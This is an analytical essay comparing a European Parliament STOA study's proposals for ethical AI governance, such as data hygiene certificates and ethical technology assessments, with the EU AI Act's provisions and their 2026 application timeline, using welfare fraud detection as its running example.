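Much of the cost of an assessment does not depend on the supplier's size. If an assessment costs €30,000, it adds 3 per cent to a contract worth €1 million and 30 per cent to one worth €100,000. Large suppliers could come to favour the requirement because it would drive away smaller competitors. One remedy is a lighter procedure. Mbuy and Ortolani (2022), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment for an Ethical Use of AI in SMEs*, designed their assessment for small and medium-sized enterprises. But a small firm can build a system that affects many people, and wrongly losing a benefit harms a claimant just as much when the supplier is small. It would be fairer to keep the assessment as thorough as the risk requires and have the public buyer pay for it.

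Public buyers may be short of money too. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues describe in *Public Values and Technological Change* how the Dutch central government passed many tasks to municipalities without giving them more resources. Local governments often see using data as the most efficient way to cope, and some combine data sources to predict welfare fraud. An authority that turned to AI because it could not afford enough staff will also struggle to find staff to assess the AI. The price would have to include the assessment from the start, and some systems would then no longer save money.

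A single process for all sectors lets citizens and auditors compare one authority with another, but the same questions must then suit a hospital, a welfare office and a road department that uses AI to find potholes. The EU expert group's assessment list of July 2020 instead lets organisations add or ignore elements to suit their sector, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reported at the time. The road department can therefore skip irrelevant questions about vulnerable patients, but a welfare office can also skip questions it would rather not answer. A common process could allow short answers but require organisations to give a reason for every question they skip.

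### Ethics in the place of law

A more basic criticism is that such procedures can hinder legislation. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, accuse companies that set up ethics boards and guidelines of ethics-washing. They add that ethical debate can direct attention to the wrong question. In their example of self-driving cars, the public discusses whom a car should hit in an imaginary dilemma instead of why Uber is allowed to test poorly developed systems on public roads.

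Delacroix and Wagner also fear that ethics dilutes fundamental rights. The draft of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI called these rights the "bedrock" of its principles, but then turned them into instructions such as "do good" and "do no harm", which they consider extraordinarily far removed from actual rights. They see the same danger in the final version, on which van Wynsberghe builds. This matters to claimants because, if fairness is one principle among several, an office can write in its accountability report that it weighed fairness against savings and chose the savings. But if the model discriminates unlawfully, a court can rule that the office had no right to make that choice.

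Public institutions can also use ethics to avoid political conflict. Casiraghi uses the term "ethification" for the growing tendency to discuss the governance of technology in terms of ethics and to give ethics experts an institutional role. The Commission created its biotechnology ethics group when citizens and member states were resisting its plans for economic growth. Germans opposed some genetic engineering, for instance, while the British were more accepting, and expert opinions allowed the EU to address such matters without open conflict. Green members of the European Parliament said that many public-interest groups saw the ethics group as "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". The Parliament later complained that the group paid too much attention to the interests of research and too little to the effects on society, and a new group replaced it in 1997. An ethics assessment of a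 fraud model could have the same calming effect. But whether the state should investigate poor people more closely than tax evaders remains a political question, not a technical one, even after an ethicist has reported on the software.

Delacroix and Wagner want ethics to stay involved as the "critical best friend" of legal regulation. Their model is British health care, where professional ethics and law have developed together. They also examine a Quebec bill that would have made computing part of engineering and required practitioners to hold a licence. Professional licensing bodies could help with van Wynsberghe's problem of who is qualified, since a licensed developer has duties that an employer cannot simply cancel.

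Delacroix and Wagner complain that declarations on AI ethics assign no clear responsibility to anyone. This applies less to the study's policy options, under which particular organisations would produce particular documents. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who wrote the study, also set out to get from ethics to legislation, so she is very unlikely to have meant ethics as a substitute for it. STOA's earlier study of algorithms likewise included a separate policy option for regulatory oversight and legal liability. The criticism that ethics takes the place of legislation would apply fully, however, if governments adopted her options as a voluntary code and then cited the code as a reason not to legislate.

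### Certification and algorithmic bias

On 23 March 2021, nine months after it published van Wynsberghe's study, STOA held an online workshop with three EU-funded research projects on the ethics of new technologies. Members of the Parliament, privacy engineers, academics and developers on one panel agreed that certification schemes and self-regulation are not enough to address algorithmic bias or to restore transparency and accountability (García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues, *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies*, 2021). The discussion favoured EU-wide policy and enforceable standards.

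García Higuera and colleagues report this conclusion in one sentence, without the arguments behind it, and do not mention van Wynsberghe's study. It records a panel's opinion, not a finding about any particular scheme. The case of the large families still supports it, since that bias came from the developers' choice of what to reward, which no inspection of the data would reveal. A certificate can be useful without being sufficient, though, and van Wynsberghe does not propose to rely on one alone. The ethical technology assessment could find what the certifier missed. The panel's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because an office that assesses itself and then responds to its own assessment is regulating itself, no matter how much of the process it documents.

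The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) supports certification and proposes making it stricter, with monitoring and enforcement to prevent fraudulent use of an AI label. It also proposes independent funding, which could come from a fee that certified providers pay. But a certifier that depends on fees from the providers it assesses has a reason not to fail them, especially if they can switch to another certifier. A common fund that pays whichever certifier the scheme assigns would remove much of that incentive.

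The Forum also recommends using public procurement to encourage uptake, which suits van Wynsberghe's proposal because the customers in it are public bodies. If welfare offices refused to buy any model without a data hygiene certificate, suppliers would have to get one even if no law required it. But procurement rules put pressure on the seller and do little about an office that buys a certified model and then gives its caseworkers three minutes to check each result. Only an authority outside the office, with the power to suspend the system, could stop this.

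## How the options compare with the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lets national authorities stop an office from using a dangerous or unlawful AI system. It also has a counterpart to each of Aimee van Wynsberghe's main options. But the Parliament did not list her study among its sources when it asked for such a law in 2020, and much of what the study and the Act share is older than the study.

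The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure in some other cases and leaves most remaining systems alone. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that selects welfare claims for a fraud check probably falls into this category, although an office might argue that the model only chooses which files to read. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, and some on the deployer, who uses it, so an authority that builds its own model for its own use has both sets of duties.

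### From the White Paper to the Act

As a candidate for President of the Commission in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a White Paper for consultation in February 2020 (Larsson, *AI in the EU*, 2021). The White Paper proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight.

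The Parliament cannot propose laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to propose them, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The Legal Affairs Committee drafted such a request, with a complete draft regulation attached, in the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020, A9-0186/2020). The Parliament adopted the request as a resolution on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley.

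The committee reasoned much as van Wynsberghe did. It considered the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI a good starting point, but one that could not ensure fair conduct. It argued that ethical principles are effective only if the law includes them and specifies who must check compliance.

### Evidence of influence

The preamble to the committee's report lists five STOA works, including the study by Bird and colleagues, the earlier study on algorithmic accountability and a briefing by Kritikos. It does not list van Wynsberghe's study, which had come out almost four months earlier. Evas, who assessed the benefits of EU action for the same resolution, cites Bird and colleagues and Kritikos's briefing in her footnotes, but not van Wynsberghe. The adopted resolution (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) cites Evas.

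The dates also make it unlikely that the study influenced the resolution much. Members were already amending the draft on 29 May 2020, before the study came out in June, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane Séjourné related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The drafters could have seen van Wynsberghe's work before publication, since Eva Kaili, who proposed the study, and Ibán García del Blanco, who led the work on the resolution, belonged to the same political group, but this doesn't show that they did.

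The resemblances may have other origins. Karapiperis (2020), in a presentation at the Parliament that February, summarised policy options from STOA's 2019 studies. One was an algorithmic impact assessment, in which an organisation would state a system's purpose and intended use, assess itself, plan how to reduce harm and let the public challenge failures. This assessment covers much of what van Wynsberghe proposed under clear goals and ethical technology assessment. The White Paper had already proposed requirements for data and records, and both she and the Commission drew on the Guidelines.

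The Act cites the resolution in a footnote, reproduced in the online compilation *Recital (5)*, but evidence linking the study to the resolution is missing. STOA still listed the study among the Parliament's AI research in February 2021, two months before the Commission's proposal, so officials could easily have found it. Members could also have picked up its ideas in debate, as the Parliament's special committee on AI held 30 hearings between September 2020 and March 2022. Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, analysed two of them and found that members generally recognised the danger of bias and wanted regulation, but they could have reached that view without any one study. A citation in a hearing, or in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, would be much better evidence of influence than a similar idea in the Act.

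### The options and their counterparts

The table pairs van Wynsberghe's options, and two wider elements of her argument, with the closest provisions of the Act. Most of the public information is in an EU database, but only authorities can see the entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

| In the study | Nearest provisions in the Act | Who has to comply | What the public can see |
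|---|---|---|---|
| Data hygiene certificate | Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | A brief description of the data the system uses |
| Demonstration of clear goals | "Intended purpose" and technical documentation (Articles 3 and 11) | Provider | The intended purpose |
| Ethical technology assessment | Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Nothing directly |
| Ethical technology assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | A summary of the findings, if the deployer is a public authority |
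| Accountability report | Technical documentation and registration (Articles 11 and 49) | Provider; public authorities also register their use | The database entry, but not the full documentation |
| Constant monitoring | Monitoring duties (Articles 26 and 72) | Deployer and provider | Nothing routinely |
| AI as a social experiment | Sandboxes and real-world testing (Articles 57 and 60) | Providers that choose to take part | Usually nothing without the provider's agreement |

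### Data and goals

Article 10 requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine where the data came from and whether biases in them could lead to discrimination. If investigators had checked one district more heavily than another, the provider would have to take account of that, even if every record was accurate.

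However, nobody outside the company normally confirms that it did this. For most uses in Annex III, including welfare, the provider checks its own compliance, signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The welfare office therefore has to rely on the supplier's own declaration, whereas a certification scheme could have given it confirmation from someone outside the company.

Checking for bias may also require sensitive data. To tell whether a model treats an ethnic minority worse, a developer needs some information about who belongs to that minority, but EU data protection law restricts its use. The Act allows such data to be used for detecting bias under strict conditions, and amendments in 2026 extended the legal basis for this, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A data hygiene scheme would have faced the same restriction on sensitive data.

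The "intended purpose" is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. The technical documentation must also state what the system is "designed to optimise for". An inspector could therefore discover that a supplier had optimised its model to find large overpayments, at the expense of large families. The documentation goes only to authorities that request it, so claimants could not find this in the database.

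The Act does not require the office to show that the model would find more overpayments than two extra investigators would for the same money. It does rule out some goals, even if an authority states them clearly. For example, the ban on social scoring would probably stop a ministry from scoring citizens for political loyalty and treating those with low scores worse in unrelated matters.

### Assessment and accountability

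Article 9 requires providers to repeat their risk management throughout a system's life, but it covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, a provider can warn an office against giving caseworkers only three minutes to check each result, but it has no control over the office's staffing.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is meant to deal with the office's side. Before first using the system, the office has to describe:

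- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harm they could suffer;
- how human beings will oversee the system;
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest counterpart to van Wynsberghe's assessment. The European Parliament wanted public authorities to assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk AI for decisions with a significant impact on citizens. The Commission left this out of its 2021 proposal, the Parliament put it back in 2023, and the final law contains a narrower version. In 2023 the Parliament also wanted deployers to consult representatives of the people affected, but the final text makes consultation optional. It also doesn't require deployers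 to involve an ethicist.

The assessment also partly serves as an accountability report, since the office must say how it will respond to harm. But the office does not have to answer each finding, and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) receives the results but does not have to approve them. Deployers that breach their general duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act's list of such breaches omits Article 27. Penalties for skipping the assessment therefore depend on national law, and each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined at all.

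The Act does more for an individual claimant. An office must tell her when a high-risk system helps make a decision about her, and if the decision harms her significantly, she can ask for an explanation of the system's role. An accountability report covers the system as a whole and might never mention her case.

"Logging" means different things in the two texts. Under Article 12, a high-risk system automatically records events while it operates. STOA describes a log of ethical decisions that people make before deployment. An Article 12 log could show when the model flagged a claimant, while STOA's log could show why the office thought it acceptable to flag people like her. The Act's technical documentation contains some of this reasoning, since providers must explain their main design choices, but it is the supplier's reasoning and not the office's.

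### Monitoring and experiments

Providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. The office must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authority. Monitoring could reveal errors that logs from before the launch could not, such as those that follow a change in the benefit rules, but only if the office notices them or passes on the data. If neither the office nor the provider acts, the authority can order the system's withdrawal.

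The Act does not treat AI in general as a social experiment, but it regulates some experiments. In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision. Article 60 allows tests of Annex III systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests, and can withdraw at any time without being disadvantaged. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

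These rules resemble van de Poel's conditions for social experiments, but they stop applying when the test ends. Once the system enters ordinary service, the office can use it on every claimant without asking for consent. Van Wynsberghe would still consider this an experiment, because nobody has much experience of the system in use. The Act's monitoring duties partly reflect this uncertainty, but they don't give claimants a right to withdraw, which would be hard to allow in fraud detection.

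### The certificate of ethical compliance

The Parliament's 2020 draft went further towards certification than the Act does. A national supervisory authority would have assessed every high-risk system and issued a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to those that passed. Developers and users of other systems could have applied voluntarily. The Parliament also suggested that suppliers of high-risk AI should need the certificate to compete for public contracts, so a welfare office buying such a system would have had to choose a certified one.

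The certificate would have covered the whole system, while van Wynsberghe's would have covered only the system's data. The Commission replaced the whole-system certificate with a conformity assessment, which most providers of Annex III systems carry out themselves. Outside bodies certify some systems, mainly in biometrics and in products such as medical devices that already need independent testing. Providers of AI that is not high-risk can follow voluntary codes of conduct.

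This removed an independent check, but it also spared the regulator a difficult task. An official certifying "ethical compliance" would have had to decide which definition of fairness a fraud-detection model should meet. It is easier to check whether a provider examined its data for discrimination, and easier for a company to challenge the result in court.

### One process for all, or duties by risk

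The Act and van Wynsberghe's process both apply across sectors, but they differ in which systems need an assessment and what the assessor has to ask. Kritikos describes van Wynsberghe's process as "horizontal" and intended for public bodies and their suppliers, and mentions no exemption for low-risk systems. The Act also covers private employers and banks, but requires no assessment of most systems outside its high-risk categories.

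Suppose a road department trains a model on residents' reports to find potholes. People in richer districts report more potholes, so the model sends more repair crews there. Annex III probably does not cover this use, and the department may not have violated anyone's rights, but an ethical technology assessment could still find the problem by asking who benefits. The best argument for a horizontal process follows from the idea of a social experiment, because a list of high-risk uses is a prediction about where harm will occur. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only with evidence of risk, and perhaps nobody is looking for that evidence in a system that required no assessment.

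The argument for ranking AI systems by risk is that money and staff attention are limited. If a city uses 50 systems and each assessment costs €30,000, assessing them all costs €1.5 million, much of it spent on spelling checkers and room-booking tools. Staff who have filled in 45 unnecessary forms are also unlikely to take the next five seriously. A short screening of every system, followed by a full assessment where the answers raise concerns, would avoid much of this cost and might still catch the pothole model.

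Evas cites research in which reading ethics guidelines had no significant effect on software developers' decisions, and a study in which developers considered ethics impractical and remote from their work. These findings are good evidence against voluntary guidelines but provide little evidence about a compulsory ethical assessment, which a legislature could create by making van Wynsberghe's process binding. The harder problem is making the legal duty definite enough to enforce. If the law covers only questions that a court can decide, it leaves political questions, such as whether to pursue welfare fraud harder than tax evasion, to politicians, who might not consider them.

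In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 experts on European AI policy in mid-2024, and few of the experts came from industry. The experts agreed that whether AI rules last will probably depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. They wanted more citizen participation but thought it unlikely. If they are right, an authority with enough inspectors and a short list of high-risk uses would protect claimants better than a universal process that nobody checks.

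### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties in this comparison do not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to digital laws. The changes became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery now apply from 2 August 2028.

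A welfare office can therefore start using a fraud model in December 2026 without a fundamental rights impact assessment, and its supplier does not yet have to meet Article 10. Older systems may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave providers and deployers until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use by public authorities into compliance.

The bans, including the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and two new ones took effect on 2 December 2026. Duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. The General Data Protection Regulation still applies too. It requires a data protection impact assessment where the use of personal data poses a high risk, and it restricts fully automated decisions that have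 legal or similarly serious effects.

Article 27 does not yet apply, so no office has had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under it, and there is no evidence of how the duty works in practice. Voluntary assessments can show which questions are useful, but they are a poor guide to how candid an office will be when a regulator receives its answers and the public can read a summary, because the offices that volunteer probably have the least to hide.
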